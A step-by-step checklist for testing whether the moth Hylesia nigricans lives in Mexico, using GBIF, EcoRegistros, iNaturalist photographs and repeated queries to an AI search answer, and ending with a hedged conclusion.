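All these checks can be applied to the claim that *Hylesia nigricans* lives in Mexico. A reader needs only a browser:

1. Make the claim precise. Here it means that the moth has a wild population in Mexico. A stray moth in a shipment would not count.
2. Enter the scientific name in GBIF's name-matching tool. Note the match type and any synonyms. If only *Hylesia* matches, facts about the genus can't settle the question. Common names such as *azotador*, which Mexicans use for any stinging caterpillar, are too broad to help.
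3. Find a source that lists countries. EcoRegistros, a website of wildlife records, gives Argentina, Uruguay, Paraguay, southern Brazil and parts of Bolivia. The English Wikipedia article gave only Argentina and Brazil, according to the iNaturalist user annemirdl, in *Hylesia nigricans in Mexico?* The two lists disagree about three countries, but neither includes Mexico. A specialist's catalog would be stronger evidence than either.
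4. Open any Mexican records and look at the photographs. The Wikipedia article used to show a caterpillar from Mexico, which annemirdl thinks was another species. People compared their own photographs with it and added more Mexican records to iNaturalist. Many records that copy one mistake are not independent evidence.
5. Open the pages that the AI answer cites and look for the claim. A mislabeled photograph does not count as confirmation.
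6. Ask the search engine the same question ten times over several days. If it says yes six times and no four times, the entropy is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two possible answers. The AI answer is then almost worthless as evidence. Ten yeses would have an entropy of zero, but they could all come from the same photograph.
7. Write only what the evidence supports. The one explicit statement that the moth does not occur in Mexico comes from a Mexican moth specialist, and annemirdl reports it secondhand. A careful answer would be: "The sources checked place this moth in South America and do not list Mexico. Some photographs from Mexico carry its name, but they may show other species."
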